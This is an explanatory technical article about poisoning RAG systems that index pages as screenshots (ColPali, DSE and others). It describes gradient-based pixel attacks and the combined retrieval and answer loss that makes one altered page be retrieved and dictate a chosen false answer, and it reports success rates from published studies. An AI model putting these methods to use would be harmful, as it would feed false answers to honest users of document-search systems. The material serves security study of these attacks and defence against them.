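# Poisoning retrieval systems that index documents as page screenshots

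## How does a system search documents as pictures of pages, and what is a poisoned page?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds documents and an AI model uses them to answer a question. A company might use RAG to let staff ask questions about its manuals, contracts and financial reports without retraining a model whenever a document changes. The retriever scores every stored item against the user's query and returns the few with the highest scores, called the "top k". The generator then reads those items and writes the answer.

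Most RAG systems work on text. Since 2024, researchers have developed another design that skips text extraction and indexes each PDF page or slide as a picture, producing a page-image index. The generator is then a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images as input. This design creates a security problem because someone who can slip a single picture into the collection may be able to influence the system's answers.

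### One page, two pipelines

For example, a page in an energy report has a paragraph of text above a chart of electricity generation by hour of the day. A user asks which hour had the highest generation in 2019.

*ColPali* (2024), the paper behind a widely used page-image retriever, describes the usual steps a text pipeline takes before anyone can search for a page. A parser extracts the text layer, the machine-readable characters stored in the file. If the page is a scan, optical character recognition (OCR) converts the image into characters instead. A layout model identifies titles, paragraphs, tables and figures. Another step splits the text into chunks, on average about two per page in the paper's measurements. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. To answer a query, the system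 turns it into a vector too, fetches the nearest chunks, and passes their text to a language model.

Information in the chart tends to get lost here. The simplest set-up in the paper discards figures as noise. A more careful one either runs OCR on the chart, which can recover the axis labels but little about the heights of the bars, or uses a vision-language model to write a caption.

The page-image pipeline first renders each page as a picture, much as a screen would show it. A vision-language model divides the picture into a grid of small patches and computes either one embedding vector for the whole page or one for each patch. These vectors go into the index. When a query arrives, the system embeds its words in the same space, compares them with the stored vectors and passes the k best-matching pages to the generator as pictures, so the generator receives the bars of a chart as well as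 its labels. The system can do all this without transcribing the page, in which case a filter or an administrator has no transcript to check.

The index instead holds vectors, which people cannot read. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) describes the prevailing form as about a thousand vectors per page, often in a database that a third party runs. The vectors still carry the page's writing. In an attack built to recover it, the researchers trained a model to redraw pages from the stored vectors alone, and OCR on the redrawn pages recovered 47% of the original words. Ordinary search never turns the vectors back into words.

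The generator usually receives several retrieved pages, and pipelines differ in how they combine them. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *VisRAG*, built an early complete pipeline from page image to answer and tried three methods. The first joined the pages side by side into one wide image. The second had the model answer from each page separately and kept the answer with the highest confidence, weighted by that page's retrieval score. The third used models that accept several images at once. Joining pages lowered a small single-image model's accuracy from 36% with one page to 29% with three, while GPT-4o, which accepts several images, improved from 52% to 55%. The weighted method matters for security because a page with an unusually high retrieval score also has more influence over the answer.

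### One vector per page, or one per patch

Retrievers differ in how much of a page they keep. Document Screenshot Embedding (DSE), which Ma, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Unifying Multimodal Retrieval via Document Screenshot Embedding*, compresses everything into one vector. By default it resizes a screenshot to 1,344 by 1,344 pixels, crops it into 16 tiles and divides each tile into 576 patches. A shrunken copy of the whole page goes in as well, to supply the overview. A language model reads the resulting sequence, and its internal state at the last position becomes the page's embedding. The query passes through the same language model, and the retriever compares the two vectors by cosine similarity:

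$$\mathrm{Sim}(q,d)=\frac{V_q\cdot V_d}{\lVert V_q\rVert\,\lVert V_d\rVert}$$

Here $V_q$ is the query's vector, $V_d$ is the page's vector, and the denominator divides out their lengths, so only direction counts. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. VisRAG's retriever also uses one vector and cosine similarity, but it computes that vector as a weighted average over all positions in the sequence, with later positions weighted more.

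ColPali keeps the patches apart. It represents a page by 1,024 patch vectors of 128 numbers each, plus six more from a short fixed prompt, and it represents a query by one vector per token (a word or a piece of a word). The score is MaxSim, also known as late interaction because query and page meet only at this final step:

$$\mathrm{MaxSim}(q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{N_q}\;\max_{1\le j\le N_d}\;\langle q_i,d_j\rangle$$

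Here $q_i$ is the vector of the i-th query token, $d_j$ is the vector of the j-th patch, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product, which measures how well two vectors match. $N_q$ and $N_d$ are the numbers of query and page vectors. For each query token, the retriever takes the dot product with the best-matching patch, then adds up these values.

Suppose a query has two tokens and a page has three patches. The first token has similarities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 to the patches, and the second has 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4. MaxSim adds each token's best match, 0.9 and 0.7, so the page scores 1.6 and the third patch has no effect. A rival page has similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 for the first token and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 for the second. Its average similarity is higher (0.55 against 0.43), but it scores only 1.2. MaxSim favours a page with a patch that closely matches each query token, wherever that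 patch sits and whatever surrounds it.

But the vision-language model computes each patch's vector in the context of the whole page, so changing one corner can shift the vectors of patches elsewhere.

MaxSim also helps show roughly why the system retrieved a page. The ColPali paper takes a page like the one in the energy report and overlays the scores for the query token "hour" on the picture. The strongest matches include the printed words "hourly" and "hours" and the chart axis that shows the hours. The model has in effect learned to read the text in the picture without an OCR step.

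Keeping a vector for every patch improves accuracy but takes much more storage. In *Nemotron ColEmbed V2*, Moreira, Ak and colleagues (2026) trained two of NVIDIA's retrievers both ways on the same data, and MaxSim beat a single averaged vector by about 12% on one and 9% on the other. Their largest model needs about 5,900 gigabytes to index a million pages, while a smaller single-vector model from the same company needs 3.8. Shortening each vector to 128 numbers reduces the large model's index to 184 gigabytes and keeps about 95% of its accuracy. Both designs are therefore practical, and an attacker may encounter either.

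### Why people index pages as pictures

*ColPali* introduced a benchmark, ViDoRe, that tests whether a retriever can find the right page for a question among pages full of tables, figures and infographics. The score is nDCG, which runs from 0 to 100 here and is higher when relevant pages are ranked nearer the top. ColPali averaged 81.3, against 67.0 for the best text pipeline, which used a commercial vision-language model to caption the figures. Much of the gain came from keeping a separate vector for each patch, since a version of the same model that averaged them into one vector scored only 58.8. Indexing was also faster because it skipped layout detection, OCR and chunking.

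Yu and colleagues then measured whole pipelines and reported that answers from page images were 20–40% more accurate, in relative terms, than answers from text. On infographics, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 51%. Page images had less of an advantage on plain prose. When Ma and colleagues searched 1.3 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages, DSE ranked a page containing the answer first for 46.2% of questions, compared with 29.5% for BM25, a classic keyword-matching formula, and 50.6% for a text retriever built on the same language model as DSE. On slides, DSE scored 75.3 and the best text method scored 59.3.

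*NanoVDR* (2026) and *DistilVDR* (2026) both report that the leading models now score above 90 on the original ViDoRe benchmark, which leaves little room to tell them apart. The current version, which Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026) describe in *ViDoRe V3*, has 26,000 pages from ten professional collections and 3,099 queries checked by people. In their tests, the best page-image retriever scored 59.8, the best text retriever 51.0 and the original ColPali 43.1. Jina-v4 allows a cleaner comparison because it accepts either form of input. It scored 57.6 from page images and 50.4 from extracted text. As of 3 February 2026, the top score on the public leaderboard was 63.42, from NVIDIA's largest Nemotron ColEmbed model.

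Page-image retrieval's lead over text retrieval can disappear when a search system adds a reranker, as many do. A reranker is a slower model that rereads the best candidates together with the query and reorders them. When Loison and colleagues added a strong text reranker to the text version of Jina-v4, its score rose from 50.4 to 63.6, level with the best page-image retriever on the February leaderboard. A visual reranker added 0.2 points to the page-image version.

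The answers differ by even less. On hard questions, which none of six language models could answer without documents, Gemini 3 Pro got 54.5% correct using page images and 52.1% using the best text pipeline. Over all questions, the text pipeline was ahead, by 64.9% to 64.5%. Two of the people who built the benchmark, Moreira and Liu, also helped build the Nemotron models that rank highest on it. But two of the benchmark's ten collections are private, and the leaderboard's maintainers run those tests.

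Results elsewhere depend on the kind of document and the task. In *Document-as-Image Representations Fall Short for Scientific Retrieval* (2026), text representations did better on scientific papers, where most of the relevant information is in the prose, while page images generally did better on ViDoRe. *Any Information Is Just Worth One Single Screenshot* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on 20 tasks with screenshots of news, products, papers and charts. When the task was to find the right screenshot for a text query, ColPali ranked it first 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the best OCR-based system. Over all 20 tasks, which included classification and question answering, an OCR-based system scored slightly higher than both ColPali and DSE.

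So the case for page images is strong where layout and graphics carry the meaning, and much weaker for ordinary prose. Page images are also convenient, since an organisation with decades of mixed PDFs and slide decks can skip the parsing chain. Some already do. *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025) mentions Colette, a self-hosted product that answers questions about technical documents from pictures of their pages.

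### What makes a page poisoned

A poisoned page is a page image that an attacker has added to the collection or altered so that the retriever returns it, the generator gives a misleading answer, or both. For an attack on the whole system, Shereen and colleagues adopt two conditions from earlier work on text-based RAG. The retrieval condition is that the retriever returns the page for the attacker's chosen queries. The generation condition is that the page, when given to the generator, makes it produce the response the attacker wants.

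In the energy example, an attacker who wants the system to name the wrong hour needs a page that ranks among the top k for that question. The generator must then base its answer on that page rather than on any genuine pages retrieved with it. A false chart does no harm unless the search retrieves it, and only limited harm if the answer stays the same, although its page still takes one of the k places from a genuine page that might have been useful.

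To meet the retrieval condition, a poisoned page must outscore other pages, so no fixed score guarantees success. If the system returns only one page and the best genuine page scores 1.6, as in the worked example, the poisoned page must score above 1.6. If the system returns five pages, the poisoned page only has to outscore the fifth-best genuine page, but the generator also receives four other pages that may contradict it. A larger k therefore makes the retrieval condition easier to meet and may make the generation condition harder.

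A single overall success rate can hide whether an attack failed because the poisoned page wasn't retrieved or because it didn't change the answer. If a page is retrieved for eight of ten chosen queries and changes the answer in half of those cases, it succeeds at retrieval 80% of the time but misleads the user 40% of the time. Shereen and colleagues report the two rates separately. In some tests they also give the poisoned page directly to the generator, so they can measure its effect on the answer even when the search would have missed it.

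Poisoning training data changes the weights a model learns, but a poisoned page leaves the retriever and the generator unchanged. The page works only while it is in the index, so if someone finds it, the operator can end the attack by deleting it.

A poisoned page also differs from a malicious user prompt, where the attacker types a query to make the model misbehave and the document collection is trustworthy. With a poisoned page, an honest user asks an ordinary question, but an attacker has tampered with the evidence, possibly long before. Defences that screen what users type therefore don't inspect the tampered page.

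### What the attacker wants and knows

An attack can be targeted or universal. A targeted attack is meant to work for one query or a small group of related queries, typically to spread a false claim about one topic. Shereen and colleagues distinguish the case where every query in the group should produce the same false answer from the case where each should produce its own. The attacker also wants the system not to retrieve the page for any other query, because a page that keeps appearing in unrelated results will attract attention. A universal attack is meant to work for every query. It is mainly useful for sabotage, since a system that gives the same useless reply to every question is out of service. The page has to resemble every possible question at once, which is much harder to achieve when the attacker does not know the models.

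How an attacker builds a poisoned page depends on their access to the retriever and the generator. In the white-box setting, the attacker has both models' weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the page's retrieval score and the generator's answer. The attacker can then start from an ordinary page and make changes too small for a reader to notice. The perturbation budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

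This is the strongest assumption, but it is not far-fetched. NVIDIA publishes the weights of the Nemotron ColEmbed models, and many other retrievers and vision-language models are free to download. An insider may know which ones the organisation uses. An outsider who obtains a copy of the index may be able to work out the retriever, since Liu, Zhang and Xiao describe a way to identify which of 13 public retrievers produced a set of stored vectors.

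In the black-box setting, the attacker does not have the target models' weights. They can ask an image generator for a page that looks relevant and visibly states the false answer. They can also optimise the pixels against one pair of substitute models, or several pairs at once, hoping the result also works on the target models.

Researchers usually assume that the attacker can add one page to the collection. An insider might upload a document to a company archive, while an outsider might put the page on a public website and wait for the system to collect it. Shereen and colleagues call this attacker weak, and it is in the sense that adding more pages would do more damage, though at a greater risk of discovery. But they also assume that the attacker has sample queries with correct answers, and page images that resemble the target's own. Their test collections contain 1,000 and 1,538 pages,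 which is small for a company archive, so a poisoned page faces less competition than it would among a million. In most of their tests the retriever also returns only one page, so a poisoned page that ranks first is the only evidence the generator receives.

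## How can altered pixels push a page up the search results?

An attacker who has the retriever's weights can change the pixels of a page unrelated to a question until it outranks the pages that answer the question. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues tested this on the retrievers DSE and ColPali in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025). They measured only where the altered page ranked. The next section covers whether such a page can also control the system's answer.

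### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) had already attacked text retrievers in a similar way in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They used HotFlip, which rewrites a passage one token at a time. A text retriever first looks up each token's vector in a fixed table. The gradient measures how small changes to that vector affect the passage's similarity to the query, so it gives the direction in which to move the vector to increase the similarity. But the attacker can't move the vector freely, because a passage has to consist of real tokens and only the vectors in the table correspond to real tokens.

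So HotFlip looks for the token in the vocabulary that comes closest to the desired change. It picks a position in the passage at random and computes this value for every possible replacement:

$$e_{t'}^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_t}\,\mathrm{sim}(q,a)$$

Here $a$ is the passage, $q$ is the query, and $e_{t'}$ is the vector of the candidate token. The second factor is the gradient of the similarity between the passage and the query with respect to the current token's vector. A high value predicts that the swap will raise the similarity, but this is an estimate because it treats the jump from one token to another as a small step. The attacker therefore runs the most promising candidates through the retriever, keeps the best one if it raises the similarity, and moves on to another position. After thousands of swaps, the passage is usually gibberish.

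The process is also slow. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the attack in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, and it took about four hours to produce one 50-token passage on a single graphics processor. They cut this to 15 minutes by targeting the average vector of a batch of queries instead of computing a gradient for each query separately.

An attacker can change pixels in small steps, whereas the tokens in a text passage must come from a fixed vocabulary. Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, and raising one slightly still leaves a valid picture, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly and adjust every pixel at once. A screenshot of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels has about 5.4 million of these values, whereas a 50-token passage has 50 positions to fill. Most individual pixels barely affect the score, but the effects add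 up. Zhuang and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to produce a page for DSE and 20 for ColPali, on a faster processor than in the text experiments.

Their method builds on the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a well-known attack on computer vision models. In general form, one step is:

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Clip}\big[\,x_i-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_i,Q)\big)\big]$$

- $x_i$ is the page image after $i$ steps, and $Q$ is the set of queries the attacker is targeting.
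- $L$ is the loss, a number that falls as the page becomes more similar to those queries.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient. For every pixel value, it gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value rose.
- The sign function keeps the direction and discards the rate, leaving +1, −1 or 0 for each value.
- $\alpha$ is the step size. The minus sign in front of it makes the loss go down.
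- Clip puts any value that has gone below 0 or above 255 back into the valid range.

Suppose brightening one pixel would raise the loss a lot and brightening another would lower it slightly. The update darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by the same amount, $\alpha$. The attacker then recalculates the gradient for the new image and repeats.

This formula has no perturbation budget, so although Clip keeps each pixel a valid colour, a white pixel could turn black over many steps. Zhuang and colleagues limited the damage by restricting which pixels could change.

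### Three ways to alter the page

The direct method applies the update to the page itself. To keep the page readable, the attacker can update only a set percentage of the pixel values at each step, choosing those with the largest gradients. The selection can change between steps, so a setting of 1% can alter more than 1% of the page by the end. In the researchers' examples, the page is easier to read at 10% than at 100%, but the tampering is noticeable in both.

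The noise method learns a separate pattern, starting from a blank one, and adds it to the original page at the end. The attacker can restrict the updates in the same way. The resulting page looks blurry, and the researchers suggest that a reader might blame a slow connection or an incomplete download.

The margin method shrinks the page slightly, adds a white border and changes only the border's pixels, so everything on the original page remains legible. A wide border full of noise is easy to spot, but the narrowest border in the experiments was one pixel wide.

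How much an attacker can visibly damage the page depends on their aim. Someone who wants to ruin a search engine may not care if the page looks broken, but a seller who wants a phone to come up first for "best budget smartphone" needs customers to read the page and trust it.

Zhuang and colleagues judged the changes "barely noticeable" by looking at the pages themselves and did not test this on readers. In a test of text documents in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), people flagged 14.7% of fluent adversarial documents as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of ordinary ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to establish that readers can't tell the two apart. A similar study of altered pages would be useful.

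### When the attacker knows the questions

The main experiments used about 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages, with questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset. To choose starting pages, the researchers ran all the test questions through DSE, merged the rankings and took the bottom 100 pages. Because these pages ranked as the least relevant overall, nearly all of any rise in their ranking would be due to the attack. A real attacker could choose a page on the right subject, which ought to be easier to promote.

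In the easiest setting, the attacker knows which questions to target. The researchers picked ten test questions at random and had ChatGPT write nine similar ones for each, making ten groups of ten. They then optimised each of the 100 starting pages for each group with each of the three methods. In all 3,000 attempts, the altered page ranked first for all ten questions, with both DSE and ColPali.

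The result is striking, but the test conditions favoured the attacker. The direct and noise methods could change every pixel value, and the margin was wide enough for anyone to see. The researchers also tested each page on the same ten questions they had optimised it for, so the experiment does not establish that the page would come up for a question worded differently.

A further test, using only Donald Trump's Wikipedia article as the starting page, measured how much of a page an attacker needs to change. With the direct and noise methods, updating only 0.5% to 1% of the values at each step put the page in the top five for every target question. The margin method needed a border of about 3%, though 2% already worked well. So an attacker who knows the questions can get a high rank and keep the page readable.

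The attack needed even smaller pixel changes against ColPali than against DSE here. The paper does not explain why, but MaxSim may be part of the reason. Ten versions of the same question share most of their words, so a page can score well on all of them if a few of its patches closely match those words.

### When the questions are new

The second setting is a universal attack, in which the attacker has a log of typical queries but can't predict the exact questions. The researchers optimised each page on about 30,000 training questions and tested it on 3,610 others from the same source. They again let the direct and noise methods change every value and gave the margin method a wide border. The table gives the share of test questions for which a single inserted page reached each position.

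| Retriever | What the attacker changes | Ranked first | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | The page itself | 11.8% | 32.4% | 41.9% | 70.0% |
| DSE | Added noise | 11.4% | 31.9% | 41.0% | 69.0% |
| DSE | Margin only | 10.8% | 30.9% | 40.0% | 68.0% |
| ColPali | The page itself | 10.3% | 20.5% | 26.4% | 52.0% |
| ColPali | Added noise | 2.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% | 27.9% |
| ColPali | Margin only | 2.7% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 28.3% |

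One irrelevant page out of 1.2 million therefore entered the top 10 for 41.9% of new questions on DSE and 26.4% on ColPali. These are the paper's headline figures, and they apply to a search engine that shows ten results. A RAG system often passes fewer pages to the generator. If it passes only one, the figures fall to about 12% and 10%, and the gap between the two retrievers is much smaller.

The starting page made almost no difference. With the direct method on DSE, the top-10 rate had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points across the 100 pages. The method mattered little on DSE, but on ColPali the noise and margin methods achieved about a third of the direct method's top-10 rate. A later section explains why ColPali is harder to attack across a wide range of questions.

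Altering a page so that it ranks for many different questions visibly damages it. When the researchers allowed only small changes, no method worked well on new questions. An attacker can therefore discreetly promote one product for a few known questions, but a page that comes up for everything will probably look wrong to anyone who opens it.

An attacker who can insert several pages can aim each one at a different group of questions. The researchers sorted the training questions into 10 or 100 clusters of similar questions and made one page for each cluster. Success rose for all three methods on both retrievers, since a new question had more chances to match one of the pages. All the pages in this test started from the same screenshot, because repeating the test with others would have taken too much computing time.

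### When the documents are new too

In the hardest setting, the attacker knows neither the questions nor the documents. The researchers inserted pages they had optimised on the Wikipedia questions into the ten collections of the original ViDoRe benchmark. With the direct method on DSE, one page entered the top five for 69% of questions in the DocVQA collection and 53% in InfoVQA, a set of infographics. The rate was 7% or lower in each of the other eight collections, and below 0.1% in TAT-DQA, which contains financial reports.

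ColPali was less vulnerable than DSE on DocVQA (20%) and InfoVQA (37%), but more vulnerable on six of the other eight collections. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that ColPali is generally more robust, but on these figures, which model is more robust depends heavily on the documents.

In a collection of documents about AI, the DSE success rate also rose with more pages, from 4% with one to 24% with ten and 54% with 100. But even with 100 pages, the attack reached only 3% on TAT-DQA and 7% on a collection of French reports. The researchers suggest that these collections are too different from English Wikipedia. Language can't be the whole explanation, since TAT-DQA is in English.

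Several ViDoRe collections contain only about 1,000 pages, so the 100 inserted pages would make up roughly one page in eleven, and an administrator would have a good chance of coming across one. In the Wikipedia collection, they would make up fewer than one page in 10,000.

All these results depend on white-box access. Zhuang and colleagues note that their methods do not apply if the attacker can reach the retriever only through an online service. A real system may also compress or re-render files before indexing them, which could disturb the altered pixels, as a later section discusses.

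### Are page images more vulnerable than text?

In their abstract, Zhuang and colleagues claim that their success rates "notably exceed those observed with equivalent attacks on text-only retrievers". If this is right, an organisation that switches from text to page images makes itself easier to attack. But they did not attack any text retrievers, and the body of the paper contains no text results to compare with. The obvious results to compare with are those of the two HotFlip studies the paper cites, by Zhong and colleagues and by Li and colleagues (2025), which also used Natural Questions.

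The next table compares the pixel attack with those results and with newer ones from *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026). In every row, the attacker had the retriever's weights but did not know the test questions.

| Retriever | Form of document | Documents inserted | Counted as a success | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | Page image | 1 | Top 10 | 41.9% | Zhuang and colleagues |
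| ColPali | Page image | 1 | Top 10 | 26.4% | Zhuang and colleagues |
| Contriever | Text | 1 | Top 20 | 84.2% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | Text | 1 | Top 20 | 48.4% | Li and colleagues (2025) |
| ANCE | Text | 1 | Top 20 | 1.0% | Zhong and colleagues |
| ColBERT | Text | 1 | Top 20 | 0.1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| DPR | Text | 1 | Top 20 | 0.0% | Zhong and colleagues |
| BGE-M3 | Text | 50 | Top 20 | 21.2% | Li and colleagues (2026) |
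| Qwen3 | Text | 50 | Top 20 | 5.2% | Li and colleagues (2026) |
| GTE | Text | 50 | Top 20 | 0.0% | Li and colleagues (2026) |

Results on three of the older text retrievers support the claim. One adversarial passage almost never entered the top 20 on ANCE, DPR or ColBERT, even though the top 20 is easier to enter than the top 10. The ColBERT result is the strongest evidence because ColBERT also uses MaxSim and ColPali's design is based on it. Even with 50 passages, each lengthened from 50 to 250 tokens, Zhong and colleagues reached only 20.1% on ColBERT.

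Contriever is the clearest exception. It was more vulnerable to one passage than DSE was to one page, although the looser cut-off accounts for some of the gap. The fine-tuned version also complicates the claim. Zhong and colleagues reported 0.5% for it, but Li and colleagues (2025) got 48.4% when they ran the same code. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original table, but had received no reply from Zhong and colleagues when they wrote their paper.

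Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested nine text retrievers and found Contriever unusually vulnerable to attack. Contriever scores passages by dot product, which grows with the length of the vectors, so an attacker can raise a passage's score on many queries at once by making its vector longer. DSE uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, so this shortcut doesn't work against it.

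The 2026 results strengthen the case for the claim. Li and colleagues (2026) attacked eight text retrievers, most of them built on large language models and therefore closer to DSE in age and design than the earlier ones. Even with 50 inserted documents, attacks on seven of the eight succeeded less often on Natural Questions than attacks on DSE did with a single page. But the ranking differed across datasets. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, the success rate rose to 55% for BGE-M3 and 44% for Linq. The rate for GTE was zero on every dataset, and the researchers could not establish why.

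The conditions still differ in ways that matter:

- The text collection had 2.68 million short passages and the image collection 1.2 million pages, so an adversarial passage had more competitors.
- The text attacker usually had 50 tokens to work with, while the pixel attacker had an entire page.
- The older text retrievers are small models, with around 110 million parameters, and the version of DSE in the experiments has about two billion. Size may make a difference. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack's success on HotpotQA fell from 25% on the smallest model to 11% on the largest.

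A fairer test would attack a text retriever and a page-image retriever built on the same language model, over the same documents. One such pair is DSE and the matching text retriever trained for comparison in the same paper.

HotFlip's low success rates could also be due to a weak attack rather than a robust retriever. GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, changes several tokens at a time and consistently beat HotFlip. In one demonstration, a single GASLITE passage entered the top 10 for more than 65% of unseen questions about one concept. But when the questions had nothing in common, an attacker using GASLITE still had to insert relatively many passages. This is consistent with the idea that an attacker has less freedom to alter words than pixels when one document has to match every question.

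Text has a further handicap because an attacker normally wants the document to carry a message, and in a short passage the message takes up space that the optimiser needs. When Zhong and colleagues fixed a conspiracy slogan at the start of the passage and optimised only the rest, the success rate on Contriever dropped from 84.2% to 11.7%. The margin method also leaves the page's content untouched, but it lowered the success rate by only two percentage points on DSE. On ColPali the drop was more than 16 points, so a page image doesn't always have enough spare space either.

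For known questions, the claim looks much weaker, because text retrievers are also easy to fool:

- GASLITE consistently put its passage in first place when it targeted a single known query.
- In *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), HotFlip documents succeeded for 92% of known targets in a collection of 100,000 documents. Fluent documents that repeated the query's wording and added a false claim did equally well.
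- Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, did not need the retriever's weights. They used only the vectors that an embedding service returns and added a short optimised string to a malicious document. It entered the top five for nearly all the target questions in most of 11 collections, some of which held millions of documents.

Two of the 2026 studies tested the largest Qwen3 embedding model and got very different results. When Li and colleagues (2026) inserted 50 documents, at least one entered the model's top 20 for only 5.2% of unseen Natural Questions queries. Chang and colleagues, working with a finance collection, reported near-perfect retrieval when they wrote one document for each known question. The attacker's knowledge of the questions seems to matter more than whether the retriever indexes text or images.

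The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the abstract makes. An attacker who has the retriever's weights can probably get one page image retrieved for many unseen questions more easily than one text passage, although a controlled comparison is still missing. Indexing text instead of screenshots offers little protection at the retrieval stage against an attacker who wants to mislead people about one topic and can guess what they will ask.

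## Can one altered page be retrieved and also dictate the answer?

Zhuang and colleagues measured only where an altered page ranked. Shereen and colleagues tested whether one page can both be retrieved and make the generator give an answer the attacker has chosen. It can, but how often depends on the retriever. With CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, the page ranked first in every one-question run. With ColPali and GME, two newer retrievers that can search documents, a page often was retrieved or produced the chosen answer, but not both.

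Shereen and colleagues published the final version of their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Its success rates against ColPali are lower than those in earlier versions, so the results below come from the final version unless noted otherwise.

### Two goals for the same pixels

An attacker who poisons a text system can divide the work. PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on text-based RAG, splits the inserted document into one part that gets it retrieved and another that misleads the generator. In the page-image attack, the same pixels do both jobs. Shereen and colleagues therefore add two losses together and adjust the page to reduce the total:

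$$L=\lambda_R L_R+\lambda_G L_G$$

$L_R$ is the retrieval loss and $L_G$ is the answer loss. The attacker chooses the weights $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_G$, which set how much each loss counts.

The attacker starts with a sample of queries and divides them into targeted queries, $Q^+$, and untargeted queries, $Q^-$. The retrieval loss is:

$$L_R=\sum_{q\in Q^-}S(q,x)\;-\sum_{q\in Q^+}S(q,x)$$

Here $x$ is the altered page and $S$ is the retriever's score for a query and a page. The loss falls when the page scores higher for targeted queries or lower for untargeted ones. Suppose there is one query of each kind. If the page scores 0.3 for both, the loss is 0. If the attacker raises the targeted score to 0.8 and lowers the untargeted score to 0.2, the loss falls to −0.6.

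The answer loss also has a term for each group:

$$L_G=\sum_{q\in Q^+}\mathrm{CE}\big(G(q,C\cup\{x\}),\,a_q^+\big)+\sum_{q\in Q^-}\mathrm{CE}\big(G(q,C\cup\{x\}),\,a_q^-\big)$$

$G$ is the generator, and $C$ is the set of other pages it receives with the altered one. $a_q^+$ is the answer the attacker wants, and $a_q^-$ is the correct answer. CE is cross-entropy, which falls as the generator gives more probability to each successive token of an answer. For a two-token answer, the cross-entropy is about 1.39 if the generator gives each token a probability of 0.5, and about 0.21 if it gives each 0.9.

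The untargeted queries make the attack harder to notice. In the energy example, the attacker wants a false answer about the hour with the highest generation in 2019. When someone asks about wind farms instead, the retrieval loss discourages the system from returning the page. If the system returns it anyway, the answer loss favours a correct reply.

That second safeguard is hard to satisfy fully. The experiments start from a page that is irrelevant to every query, so if it is the only page retrieved, the generator has no evidence for the correct answer. The safeguard may do little more than keep the false answer out of unrelated replies. The researchers also measure how closely replies to untargeted queries resemble the false answer, not whether those replies are correct.

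When the system returns several pages, the attacker has to guess what the others will be. The method fills $C$ with random pages from the attacker's own sample. A real search would return the pages most relevant to the question, which are more likely to contain the correct answer and contradict the false one.

### How far each pixel can move

The researchers reduce the combined loss with projected gradient descent, which repeats the sign-based update from the previous section but also enforces a perturbation budget. In its standard form, one step is:

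$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{[x_0-\epsilon,\;x_0+\epsilon]}\big[x_t-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the original page, $x_t$ is the page after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is the budget. The projection, Proj, moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. The paper's printed formula limits each step instead of the total change, but its text describes a maximum change to the image, which the standard form enforces.

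The budget is 8/255, so no colour value can differ from its original by more than 8 levels. A white background pixel (255) can go no darker than 247, and a mid-grey value of 128 must stay between 120 and 136.

Shereen and colleagues chose a budget of 8/255 after trying several on a system that combined CLIP with the generator SmolVLM. At that budget and above, the attack met both conditions almost perfectly. They describe an altered page as "almost indistinguishable from the original", but they judged this from example pages and did not test it on readers. CLIP was the easiest of the three retrievers to attack, so a budget that works for CLIP may be too small for ColPali or GME.

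### What the experiments tested

The researchers used two collections from the ViDoRe benchmarks. One has 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence and 100 queries, each with one relevant page. The other has 1,538 pages of environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports from the restaurant industry and 52 queries, averaging 2.5 relevant pages each.

They attacked three retrievers:

- CLIP-ViT-Large has 0.4 billion parameters and represents each page by one vector. Its developers did not train it specifically to search documents, but it had 7.2 million downloads in the month before 16 October 2025.
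- GME-Qwen2-VL-2B has 2.2 billion parameters and also uses one vector per page. Its training included document search.
- ColPali-v1.3 has 3 billion parameters and is the only one of the three that keeps a vector for each patch.

CLIP is weak at retrieving page screenshots. On the ESG collection, before any attack, it ranked a relevant page first for only 13% of queries, compared with 46% for GME and 48% for ColPali. An organisation that tested retrievers on its own documents would be unlikely to choose CLIP, so the results for GME and ColPali are more useful for judging the risk. Those two ranked 30th and 37th on the ViDoRe leaderboard in May 2025 and scored within about 6% of the best model.

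The three generators were SmolVLM-Instruct, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and InternVL3-2B, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Combining each retriever with each generator gives nine systems. For each attack on each system, the researchers made five poisoned pages from five different starting pages and tested each as the only poisoned page in the collection. Unless they say otherwise, the retriever returned only the top page.

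### One question and one false answer

In the simplest attack, the researchers targeted the first query in the collection and had GPT-4o write a false answer to it. They made separate pages for each generator, so some results are given as ranges. On the AI collection, the poisoned page ranked first in all runs with CLIP, in 60–80% of runs with GME and 40–60% with ColPali. Across all nine systems, the page reached the top five in 80–100% of runs.

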